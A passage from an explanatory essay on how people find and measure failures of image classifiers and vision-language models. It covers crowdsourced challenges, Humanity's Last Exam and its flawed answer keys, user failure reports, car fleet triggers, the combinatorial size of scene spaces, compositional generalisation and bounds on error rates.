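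The 710 pairs that fooled all six classifiers are more impressive. They outnumber the pairs that fooled exactly four or exactly five, as one would expect if the classifiers share weaknesses. But all six are variants of one design, InceptionV2, from 2015 to 2022, so the 710 pairs are weak evidence about classifiers of other designs and weaker evidence about vision-language models. Disagreements also counted regardless of the classifier's confidence, so 4,780 is not a count of unknown unknowns.

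The checking took far more judgments than there were submissions:

$$10{,}668 \times 19 + 8{,}326 \times 14 = 319{,}256.$$

That comes to 67 judgments for each pair that fooled at least one classifier and 450 for each pair that fooled all six. At 15 seconds each, the judgments would take about 1,330 hours. But Parrish and colleagues collected many of them to study why raters disagree, rather than to check the pairs. The version of the data that Google first published used five ratings per pair. At that rate, checking would have needed about 53,000 judgments, or 11 per failure.

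### Why did the classifiers fail?

Two researchers went through about 2,000 of the pairs and listed seven causes of error. The second group of raters then chose among these causes, or "other", for each pair they thought the machine got wrong. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | All 4,671 pairs in this count | The 710 that fooled all six |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual depiction of the thing | 1,768 | 234 |
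| Misleading background | 1,294 | 212 |
| Looks like something else | 1,083 | 389 |
| Other | 1,035 | 125 |
| Label has several meanings | 117 | 26 |
| Artistic depiction | 59 | 15 |
| Poor image quality | 45 | 10 |
| Thing shown outside its usual context | 12 | 0 |

In the paper's counts, unusual depictions are the most frequent cause overall, although its text says the most frequent is visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. Similarity leads only among the pairs that all six classifiers got wrong, where it applies to 55%.

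These causes are weak evidence about what went on inside the classifiers. A cause entered the count if a quarter of the raters chose it, which means four out of 14. The raters also agreed little in this second task. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the first task. Raters also see only the photograph. A rater may blame the beach behind a bird, but testing whether the beach mattered requires replacing it and running the classifier again.

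The counts by label are a better guide to where to look. Of the settled "muffin" pairs, 428 did not show a muffin and 19 did, so participants apparently found mostly things that the machine had mistaken for muffins. For "bird", 1,305 settled pairs showed a bird and 43 did not, so there they seem to have found mostly birds that the machine had overlooked. An engineer would need photographs of muffin-like objects to fix the first problem and photographs of unusual birds to fix the second.

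### When people disagree, is there a failure at all?

Of the 2,781 "bird" pairs, 1,433 ended up ambiguous. Raters disagreed about paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, two thirds of the American raters said it showed a bird, 60% of the Canadians said it did not, and every Indian rater was unsure.

The wording of the question mattered more than the raters' country. The first group of raters judged whether the label was in the image, while the second read a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. This change moved 36% of the 8,326 pairs to a different category, nearly always into or out of "ambiguous". Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. About half of the pairs that were ambiguous in the first task got a clear answer in the second, perhaps because the machine's answer influenced some raters. After allowing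 for differences between individual raters, the wording explained 7.9% of the variation in judgments, the label 5.7% and the raters' country 1.0%.

Some of the 38.5% of submissions that people disagreed about may still be useful. People disagree about a photograph for different reasons, and only some of these mean that there was no failure to find.

Some photographs do not contain enough information to determine the right label. People in white coats may be physicians or chemists, and adding more raters will not settle which. As with the blurred wolf or husky, a classifier that picks either answer has not failed. If it answers "physician" with a confidence of 0.97, that confidence is higher than the photograph supports, but showing this requires testing the classifier's confidence rather than its label.

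By contrast, everyone can see what the roast chicken is, and they disagree only about whether "bird" should cover it. As with the Bichon Frise, that depends on what the system is for, so whoever runs it can decide. Once the raters have a definition, the pair becomes a usable test, and a team that discards it as ambiguous may lose a real failure. The same risk applies to paintings and mascots, which are also the kind of unusual depiction that classifiers get wrong.

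In other cases, some raters know more than others. British people call a certain bird a redbreast, while Americans call it a robin, and somebody who has never been to a Thanksgiving dinner will struggle to recognise one. A majority vote can then overrule the raters who are right. Parrish and colleagues recommend choosing raters from the communities that the system will affect, which helps with this problem but not with the white coats.

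### Only birds and bicycles

A challenge can also avoid ambiguity by using a task with almost no unclear cases. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which every valid image shows either an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. Defenders would submit classifiers, and attackers would receive the code and the trained model and look for an image that the classifier got wrong. Attackers could tamper with pixels or submit an ordinary photograph found by trial and error.

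A classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain. It could abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary images, so that defenders couldn't submit a classifier that always abstained. It could abstain freely on images submitted by attackers, but one confident error on them would count as a defeat if all the human judges agreed on what the image showed. Half of the prize money would go to the first classifier that survived 90 days of attacks, and attackers would win smaller sums for each classifier they broke.

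Unanimity is a much stricter rule than the two-thirds majority of CATS4ML, and it becomes stricter as the number of judges grows. If each judge independently gives the obvious answer 95% of the time, five judges will be unanimous on 77% of the clear images, but 19 judges on only 38%. The two-thirds rule would accept nearly all of the clear images. Unanimity makes sense here because a single wrongly accepted image would decide the contest. It would reject too many real failures if the goal were to collect as many as possible.

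The paper was written before the contest began, so it is evidence about how to write the rules, not about what attackers found. The open contest would start only after researchers had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Even if a classifier had lasted 90 days, that would have shown only that the people who tried to break it had failed, which means little if few skilled people tried. A system that tells birds from bicycles also has a much narrower task than one that has to describe a street.

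### A bounty for harms

In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could show harm from the system it had used to crop photographs for previews. The system scored each part of a photograph by how likely people were to look at it, and the crop kept the highest-scoring part. Bogdan Kulynych won first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them until their scores rose. The alterations tended to make the faces look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

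A photograph has no single correct crop, so none of these faces is a failure case in the way that a white dog labelled "cat" is. The finding is a tendency across many images. A bounty can turn up findings like this because entrants, not the company, decide what counts as harm. The judges then have to compare findings that have no common measure.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public collection of academic questions that leading AI models got wrong. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, published a version in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which describes how nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. Several models answered each new question. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if all of them failed, but a multiple-choice question could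 go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them, or 19%. Expert reviewers cut these to about 6,000 candidates. Scale AI reports that the first public version had 2,700 questions, and that 2,500 remained after readers pointed out errors and the team removed questions that a web search could answer. The organisers keep another set private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

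Only about 14% of the questions, roughly 350, need an image, and even these are often poor tests of vision. One sample question shows a Roman tombstone inscription and asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script. A model can identify every letter and still fail because it can't translate Palmyrene.

HLE is more useful here for showing what happens when people collect only failures. Reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full, and a question with a wrong answer key passes the filter almost automatically. If just 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that got through.

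The measured rates are about that high. The organisers' last audit before release put expert disagreement with the public answers at 15.4%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, which develops its own models, reviewed the whole collection. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could concern the question, the answer or the worked solution, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. But eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected collection, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had contained an error, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to errors in the exam.

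Scores have risen quickly, from 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 25.3% for its later GPT-5, according to the *Nature* article. The leading model on the public leaderboard had reached about 38% by early 2026 (*Watson & Holmes*, 2026), and newer models have very probably passed that. In the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. If experts dispute about 15% of the answers, a score much above 85% on the uncorrected questions would be suspicious. The developers of recent models have also had access to the public questions, so a rising score no longer shows by itself that the underlying weakness is gone.

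### What users can report

Participants in these challenges set out to find failures, while users come across them when doing something else. Users also see the inputs the system really receives, including kinds that no test set contains. Software companies have long collected bug reports from their users. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do something similar for vision systems.

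A bug report can lead a programmer to the faulty line of code, but a single report that a camera failed to notice somebody's glasses doesn't show a developer what to fix, because there is no faulty line and the error may be a one-off. Developers need many reports to see a pattern, but nobody wants to read thousands of them. Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder, a tool that sorts them.

Each report is about a sentence long and in the user's own words, such as "the glasses have thin frames". Deblinder extracts the key phrases and turns each one into a list of 300 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It then draws the phrases on a map, where "frames" and "rims" appear close together, "helmet" and "hat" appear in another corner, and more frequent phrases are in larger type. The developer clicks on a phrase, reads the reports that contain it, and groups those that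 seem related under a hypothesis such as "misses glasses with thin or clear frames".

The hypothesis still needs a test, because reports describe only the failures. Suppose that a glasses detector is wrong on 1% of the people who wear glasses, and that 30% of the reports about them mention clear frames. What the developer wants to know is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{clear frames}) = \frac{P(\text{clear frames} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{error})}{P(\text{clear frames})}.$$

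If 30% of all wearers have clear frames, the error rate for those wearers is 1%, the same as for everyone else, and clear frames are not a failure mode. If only 3% have them, their error rate is 10%. The reports are identical in both cases. The users' explanations may also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames all wore them low on the nose, and the position caused the errors.

Deblinder offers a check for each problem. The developer can search the photo site Flickr for new pictures that fit the hypothesis, run the detector on them and count the errors. She can also download a picture, darken the frames in an image editor and upload it again to see whether the detector's output changes, a check that the CATS4ML list of causes lacked.

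Cabrera and colleagues tried the tool on a detector that was right on over 99% of celebrity portraits. Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, each used the tool for part of an hour-long session. Seven identified thin, clear or missing rims as a theme in the reports, five identified dark or tinted lenses, and four identified hidden eyes. Because all ten read the same reports, their agreement shows that the map makes common themes easy to find, but not that those themes correctly describe the detector's failures.

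The team then retrained the detector with 673 extra pictures, mostly chosen to match these hypotheses, and compared it with one retrained on 644 extra pictures of ordinary people with and without glasses. The targeted pictures helped more at almost every size of training set, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. Because the comparison used the original test set, it shows that the advice was useful overall, but not how many errors on clear frames remained.

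None of the reports came from users. The team paid workers to describe 218 failures it already had, 163 from the glasses detector and 55 from a captioning system. The captioning system often mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there when the image showed a standing dog. So the study tests whether people can describe a failure and whether developers can use the descriptions, but not whether users would notice a failure and bother to report it.

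Users probably would not notice many of a system's errors. If a photo app handles 10 million pictures a day and mislabels one in 10,000, it makes 1,000 errors a day. If users notice one in ten of these and report one in a hundred of those they notice, the company gets one report a day.

Users' reports will also include false alarms more readily than omissions. Somebody who searches her photographs for "dog" sees at once if a cat turns up, but she won't notice that the app has filed a white dog under "cat" unless she remembers the picture and misses it. Cabrera and colleagues add that, to report errors, users must see the system's answer directly and understand the input. A radiologist could report errors on X-rays, but most of her patients could not. Many people also never see the output of the systems that judge them, so they cannot report errors in it.

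### Cars that report by themselves

Some carmakers, including Tesla, collect failures without asking the driver to write anything. Engineers set conditions, known as triggers, and when one is met, the car saves a few seconds of video and sensor data and uploads them. A trigger might fire when the driver brakes hard although the vision system detects no obstacle, when camera and radar data conflict about an object, or when a detected pedestrian repeatedly disappears and reappears between frames.

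The advantage is scale, which no public challenge comes close to matching. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles, so a situation that occurs once in a million miles will come up about 30 times a day. One person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a century.

The trigger is a crude substitute for the correct labels that deployed systems lack. Drivers brake hard for many reasons. If each car does so once every 100 miles, the fleet produces 300,000 clips a day, and the 30 interesting ones are one in 10,000. At 20 seconds per clip, reviewers would need about 1,700 hours for each day of driving. Engineers can narrow the trigger, for example by requiring that the vision system also reported nothing ahead. Each added condition saves reviewing time but excludes some failures that the engineers had not thought of.

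Triggers are also very effective for collecting training pictures of a failure that engineers already know about. If they learn that the detector misreads bicycles on a rack at the back of a car, they can send the fleet a small classifier that recognises such racks and collect thousands of examples within days.

A car's uploads reveal a new failure mode only if it disturbs something that the car measures. Suppose that the vision system misses a man standing at the kerb, and its output is confident and steady. If the man stays where he is, the driver doesn't brake and no other sensor contradicts the camera. The car then uploads nothing, even though the next person the system misses may step into the road.

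## Why can't people cover the space of possible scenes by trying them?

Paid workers, contest entrants, users and cars can only find failures on scenes that they think of or come across. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that even many people with plenty of time couldn't get through all the scenes that matter, because there are far too many.

Their example is a computer-graphics program that draws a single object. Thirteen numbers control the picture, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each number can take 1,000 values, the program can draw

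$$1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$$

different images of that one object. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about $10^9$ images a year, at 30 a second. At that rate, eight billion people would need about $10^{20}$ years to see them all, which is billions of times the age of the universe. Computers wouldn't get through them either. A machine that tested a billion images a second would need about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years.

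Most scenes contain several objects, and each additional object multiplies the number of possible scenes. *Learning and generalization of compositional representations of visual scenes* (2023) used scenes made of handwritten digits, with 630 possible scenes for one digit, $630^2 = 396{,}900$ for two, and over 250 million for three. Objects also hide parts of one another. If an object has 30 patches, each of which can be visible or hidden, there are about a billion ways to cover it.

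The background matters too, because networks rely on it. In one case that Yuille and Liu describe, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. A network then labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

Yuille and Liu conclude that testing on a random sample of images becomes impractical when there are this many possibilities. They want testers to look for the worst cases instead of measuring the average, much as engineers look for the weak points of an aeroplane. If a system represents objects and their parts explicitly, testers can use that structure to work out where it will fail. With an ordinary network, they can vary scene features that often cause errors, such as shiny surfaces for systems that judge depth from two cameras. But Yuille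 and Liu admit that for most tasks it is very hard to draw up a short list of such features.

They also say the combinatorial explosion may not happen in medical images, where context varies much less than in street scenes (the pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum).

### Ten factors with five values each

A thousand values per parameter is a very fine division. Two pictures whose lighting differs by a thousandth of the range look the same to a person, so a tester would more likely use a few values, such as "day", "dusk" and "night".

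A *scene factor* is one property of a scene that can take several values. Suppose a tester lists ten of them, including viewpoint, distance, lighting, weather and background, and gives each five values. That makes

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

scenes. At one minute per scene, trying them all takes about 163,000 hours, or 81 working years of 2,000 hours each. At 15 dollars an hour, the wages come to 2.4 million dollars.

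A large company could afford that, and a thousand workers would finish in about a month. But they would have to start again whenever the engineers retrained the system. Each additional factor also multiplies the work by five, so eleven factors would take about 400 working years and thirteen would take about 10,000.

Yuille and Liu's thirteen parameters give $10^{39}$ images if each parameter takes 1,000 values, but only 1.2 billion if each takes five. Most of the larger number therefore comes from dividing each parameter so finely. They estimate that one person sees nearly 1.2 billion images in a year, but that is still too many for people to test, because checking a system's answer takes far longer than glancing at a picture.

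### How many random scenes does it take to hit a failure?

Testers don't need to try every scene if each failure shows up in many of them. Suppose a detector misses cyclists whenever they are seen from behind, at dusk, and partly hidden by a parked car. The other seven factors make no difference. A failure's *interaction order*, written $t$, is the number of factors that must take particular values together for the failure to occur. Here $t = 3$.

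If a tester picks the value of every factor at random, each of the three has a one-in-five chance of coming out right. The scene therefore triggers the failure with probability $5^{-3}$, or 1 in 125. In general the probability is $5^{-t}$, however many other factors there are. The number of random scenes that gives a 95% chance of at least one hit is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 5^{-t})}.$$

| Interaction order $t$ | Share of scenes that fail | Scenes for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at one minute per scene |
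|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 74 | 1.2 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 373 | 6.2 hours |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 1,871 | 31 hours |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | about 46,800 | 780 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 | about 29 million | 244 working years |

(With ten factors and $t = 10$, only a single scene fails. Random draws include repeats, so a tester who crossed off the scenes already tried would need 9.3 million instead of 29 million.)

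One person can therefore find the missed cyclist in a day, even after adding 90 more factors, which would raise the number of scenes to $5^{100}$.

The same reasoning applies to the $10^{39}$ images. If a failure covers a fifth of the range of each of three parameters, it includes $8 \times 10^{36}$ images, and 373 images drawn at random from the whole space have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The size of the space also has almost no effect on how precisely a sample measures average accuracy. If a system is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random images will measure that to within about half a percentage point, whether they come from a million possible images or from $10^{39}$. Yuille and Liu are right that such a sample can miss the worst cases, but the number of possible images isn't the reason.

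Failures are hard to hit when their interaction order is high, as the table shows, or when they occupy only a tiny region of the space. If a failure covers a hundredth of the range of each of three parameters instead of a fifth, only one random image in a million triggers it. A tester then needs about 3 million random images for a 95% chance of a hit, which would take 25 working years at one minute per image.

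A third difficulty arises when people have to search existing photographs, because some values of a factor appear in them far more often than others. The calculation assumes that the tester can request any scene and that all five values of a factor are equally easy to get. If three values each appear in 1% of photographs, independently of one another, only about one photograph in a million contains all three.

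Some combinations are missing even from huge image collections. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most pairs never appeared together, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. Someone who can compose scenes can include such pairs directly.

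The figure of 373 also applies to one particular failure. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 different three-factor combinations. After 373 random scenes, each has about a 5% chance of never having appeared, so about 750 remain untried. (A covering array, a list of tests in which every such combination appears at least once, leaves none.)

A tester who finds a failing image still doesn't know which three of the ten factors mattered, because there are 120 possible sets of three. She can find out by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the failure disappears, which takes about ten more tests. A person who just submits the image has found a failure case without identifying the failure mode.

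### How many factors do real failures involve?

The table is encouraging only if most failures have a low interaction order. Testers of ordinary software often assume this. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) repeats a finding from software testing that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures.

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found otherwise in software that controls trains. Tests that covered all pairs of values detected an average of 52% of the faults the researchers had planted. Covering all triples detected 57%, and covering all sets of four detected 60%. The paper suggests that faults may involve more factors than people had thought. But the gains were small, which could also mean that many of the remaining faults depended on timing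 or on the system's earlier state, which the tests didn't vary. The paper says that tests that took these into account might detect more. Someone testing a vision system can likewise miss failures by leaving an important factor off the list.

For vision, some evidence suggests that failures depend on only a few factors at a time. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) combined rotation with changes of size. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. For example, a network that gets 90% of rotated objects right and 80% of resized ones should get about 72% right when both change. One would expect this result if rotation and resizing caused errors independently, in which case testing one change at a time would reveal the weaknesses. But small losses add up, so a network that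 keeps 97% accuracy under each of ten changes would be right only about 74% of the time under all ten.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested five systems, four of them visual, on inputs with up to four distortions at once, such as blur, brightness and zoom, at several strengths. A statistical model trained only on tests with one or two distortions predicted accuracy under three or four with an aggregate error below 7%. However, the error reached about 11 percentage points when three distortions were combined and all were strong.

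Accuracy averaged over many images can follow a simple rule even if individual inputs fail in unpredictable combinations. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tracked individual inputs by giving four vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs and distorting the photograph, the text of the question, or both. Five kinds of image distortion and five kinds of text error, each at four strengths, produced 40 single tests and 400 combined tests per question.

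One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and in all 40 single tests. Of these, 155 (29%) failed in at least one combined test. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 170 out of 658 (26%). In one case the model answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but "brown" when both changes were present. Chance variation explains little of the result, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, while fewer than 1% of comparable successes turned into failures.

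Yet on those same questions the two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. On average, an affected question had failures in only six or seven of its 400 combinations. A prediction of average accuracy that can be off by several percentage points could miss these failures, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Both support using low-order tests to estimate average accuracy, but *M3-Test* shows that an input can pass every single-change test and still fail when changes are combined.

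The failures that Wan and Wang found needed at least two problems at once, one in the image and one in the text. Their tests didn't combine two image distortions, so they don't show how often a failure needs three or more problems. The tests also used blur and typing errors, and changes in viewpoint or background may have different effects. The largest of the four models tested had only 8 billion parameters.

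Even in this small space, random search found only 43% to 44% of the affected Qwen questions with 25 combinations per question. Testing combinations in an order learned from the other models' failures found about 80% with the same number of tests.

### Do all these scenes matter?

Many combinations never occur, such as a street covered in deep snow on a hot afternoon, but excluding them makes it practical to try the rest only when the list of factors is short. If 99% of the ten-factor scenes are impossible, about 98,000 remain, and one person could try them all in less than a working year. If three more factors each multiply the remaining scenes by five, trying them all would again take one person about 100 years.

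Testers also have to decide which scenes are impossible. Yuille and Liu note that the images used to train self-driving cars almost never include babies sitting in the road. A tester who removed every combination missing from the available photographs would remove that scene too.

Similar scenes raise a related problem. If two scenes look the same to a person, it seems wasteful to test both, but a system may treat them differently. Wan and Wang checked what happened when a Qwen question passed all the single tests and all 25 combinations of the strongest image and text distortions. Between 11% and 14% of such questions still failed at some lower strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, keeping the image distortion at full strength and lowering the text distortion by one step exposed more than half of the affected questions that the strongest combinations had missed. (The errors at each strength fall in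 different places in the question, so a lower strength isn't just a milder version of the same text.)

The most practical objection is that a tester should care about risk, not about the number of scenes. For a scene $s$, let $p(s)$ be how often it arises, $e(s)$ the chance that the system gets it wrong, and $h(s)$ the harm if it does. The expected harm is

$$R = \sum_s p(s)\,e(s)\,h(s).$$

A scene that will never arise adds nothing to the sum, however badly the system handles it. Testing on a random sample of real inputs automatically gives common scenes more weight, which a company with a photo app usually wants.

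Rare scenes can still make up a large part of the sum. A million kinds of scene that each arise once in 100 million inputs together account for 1% of all inputs. The harm from a single rare failure, such as missing a baby in the road, can also be enormous. The advice to look for worst cases makes most sense for failures like this.

But a company can't decide whether to release a system from a search for worst cases alone. Any realistic system will get some of the $10^{39}$ images wrong, so finding one is no surprise. The company also needs to know how often scenes like it arise and how much harm the error would do.

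### Do vision systems generalise across combinations?

The number of combinations would matter much less if a system that recognised each factor value could also handle their combinations. In the ten-factor example, five well-chosen scenes can show each of the 50 values once. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar things, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas.

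In 2018, Yuille and Liu thought it highly unlikely that deep networks "in their current forms" could deal with the combinatorial explosion. They expected networks to interpolate between patterns from training but not to go far beyond them. They thought networks would ultimately need to represent different visual properties separately, but left open whether networks could learn to do this.

Some of their criticisms are out of date. A vision-language model can answer many kinds of questions about an image, whereas they complained that most networks could do only one task. In 2022, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* found that very large networks, including one trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, were quite robust to unusual poses, although their errors showed that they still fell short of human vision.

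In simple scenes, networks can also handle new combinations. The network in *Learning and generalization of compositional representations of visual scenes* trained on 550,000 examples, out of more than 250 million possible scenes. It did about as well on pairs of digits it had never seen together as on familiar pairs.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In a 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues trained networks on images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and left some combinations out. When each property had three values and each value appeared with two of its three possible partners, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% on new ones. In a harder version with one partner per value, accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60% to 80% when the networks were trained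 on four times as many images of the same combinations.

A greater variety of combinations did help. When the training images included more than three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. The results support Yuille and Liu in one respect, because collecting more images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. But they also show that ordinary networks can recombine what they have learned if the training data is varied enough. The gaps in LAION-400M suggest that web collections don't supply such data for many pairs.

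In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, most of them synthetic. They controlled how many factor values each test image shared with the most similar training image. Nearly all the models scored perfectly when the whole combination of values had appeared in training, and none handled unseen values properly. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly fell as the number of shared values fell.

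They also built networks with a separate first stage for each property, so that training on colour, for example, wouldn't change the stage that handles shape. This raised accuracy on new combinations by an average of 23 percentage points and made the networks at most 16% larger. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, accuracy rose from 25% to 54%. So a network's design also affects how well it handles new combinations, but even the improved networks got nearly half of the CLEVR scenes wrong.

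A 2026 study addresses the question that Yuille and Liu left open. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked whether the list for a whole scene is roughly the sum of separate lists for its properties:

$$z(c_1, \dots, c_k) \approx u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}.$$

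Here $c_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the list for that value. If this holds, a network needs only $n \times k$ lists to represent $n^k$ combinations. For ten factors with five values each, 50 lists can represent all 9,765,625 scenes. For the thirteen parameters of Yuille and Liu, 13,000 lists can represent $10^{39}$ images. The study proves, for two-valued properties and under strong assumptions about training, that a network must have this structure to generalise reliably to every combination.

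Existing networks only partly have this property. The study examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The sums accounted for about 40% to 60% of the measured variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks that fitted the formula better were also more accurate on new combinations, but this correlation doesn't show that improving the fit would improve accuracy.

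Complete vision-language models have trouble with combinations too. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a range of them on captions that combined objects, attributes and relations. Having to combine these elements lowered performance consistently, but it didn't explain the whole decline.

The doubts from 2018 about what networks could learn were therefore too strong, but the problem they described remains. A system that generalises partially will probably handle many combinations that nobody has tried, but testers don't know which ones it will fail on. The results of Camposampiero and colleagues suggest starting with combinations that have little in common with the training images. The system's developers can do that, but outside testers usually can't, because they don't know what the training images contained.

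## How can one estimate the failures that searchers have missed?

Suppose a company has paid people to search for failures for months and now has a list of 500 confirmed ones. It can't tell from the list alone how often the system fails in ordinary use or how many failure modes nobody has found. It can estimate both if it also tests the system on random inputs and records how often searchers find each failure mode.

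### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs, and a list of failures leaves out the inputs that the system got right. Counting the searchers' unsuccessful tries doesn't solve this, because searchers choose what to try. Suppose that scene $s$ arises in use with frequency $p(s)$, that searchers try it with frequency $q(s)$, and that the system gets it wrong with probability $e(s)$. Then

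$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_s p(s)\,e(s), \qquad \text{searchers' success rate} = \sum_s q(s)\,e(s).$$

The detector that misses 2% of pedestrians overall misses 30% of those pushing a bicycle at night. If testers know about this weakness and spend half their tries on it, about 16% of their tries will find a failure, eight times the error rate in use. They could correct for this by weighting each failure by $p(s)/q(s)$, the frequency of scene $s$ in use divided by its frequency in testing, but they rarely know either frequency. Weighting also can't account for scenes that nobody tried.

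In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) make a similar argument about tests of language models. They point out that anyone could test a model only on its own errors. The model would then score zero, however rare those errors are.

Such a test is also unfair as a comparison. Suppose that systems A and B each get 5% of images wrong and that their errors are unrelated. On a collection of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 95%, although they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl warn that a developer can top such a ranking with a model that makes different errors, not fewer. The collection also leaves out whatever A already does well, so it can't reveal that B is worse at those things. (Real systems share many errors, which narrows the gap.)

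Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on 18 language models. They used an algorithm that removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model, and ran it with each of the 18 models in turn. On a task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

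The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when it shared a pretrained network with the filter, and none rose. Some of the reshuffling is noise, since the scores are so close that a few answers can change the order. Human annotators had also agreed less on the questions that remained after filtering, so some of the apparent difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

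Phang and colleagues have weaker evidence on failures that people collected. They examined two collections, both of text. In the later rounds of one, most models scored at chance, while the model that the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance. But only two of the models they tested had been targeted this way, so they say they can't draw strong conclusions.

That collection comes from *Adversarial NLI*, in which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) argued for this method before the criticism appeared. They found their writers "remarkably creative at finding and exploiting weaknesses", and they meant the collection to measure progress even for models not yet built. The results of Phang and colleagues partly support them, because the questions were harder for every model and stronger models still tended to do better. Nie and colleagues also retrained the target between rounds, so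 the questions weren't all aimed at one model. This makes the collection a fairer test of known weaknesses, but it still doesn't give an error rate.

Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary tests for measuring progress and add occasional contests that compare how hard it is to collect failures of different systems. If the same workers need 4 minutes per failure for one system and 40 for another, the second is harder for those workers to fool. The company can see this difference in the time per failure, but not by comparing two lists of 500 failures.

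### Do people look in the same places?

Some measurements suggest that searchers repeat what works. Counting questions became more common in each round of the study by Li and colleagues, and CATS4ML participants submitted more pairs for "bird" than for any other label. The workers in *Beat the Machine* also missed some kinds of error that inspectors found.

None of this separates the searchers' habits from the system's weaknesses. Workers may ask about numbers because the trick is familiar or because the system is bad at counting.

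Searchers probably also favour large objects near the middle of a picture, but this is only a plausible assumption. A team could test it by comparing the size and position of objects in the failures searchers found with those in a random sample of the system's errors.

### What does it mean if a random test finds no failures?

Suppose a system gets all of $n$ random inputs right. If its true error rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound $u$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

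$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The error rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 inputs without an error, 0.1% after 3,000, and 0.01% after 30,000. At one minute per image and 15 dollars an hour, checking 3,000 images costs 750 dollars and 30,000 costs 7,500. One error in the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two errors raise it to about $6.3/n$.

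The rule only works if the inputs are a random sample of what the system will receive and each one is a separate trial. Three thousand consecutive frames from one car camera show much the same street, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 trials. The system also has to stay the same. If engineers retrain it until it passes the same 3,000 images, the result no longer supports the bound.

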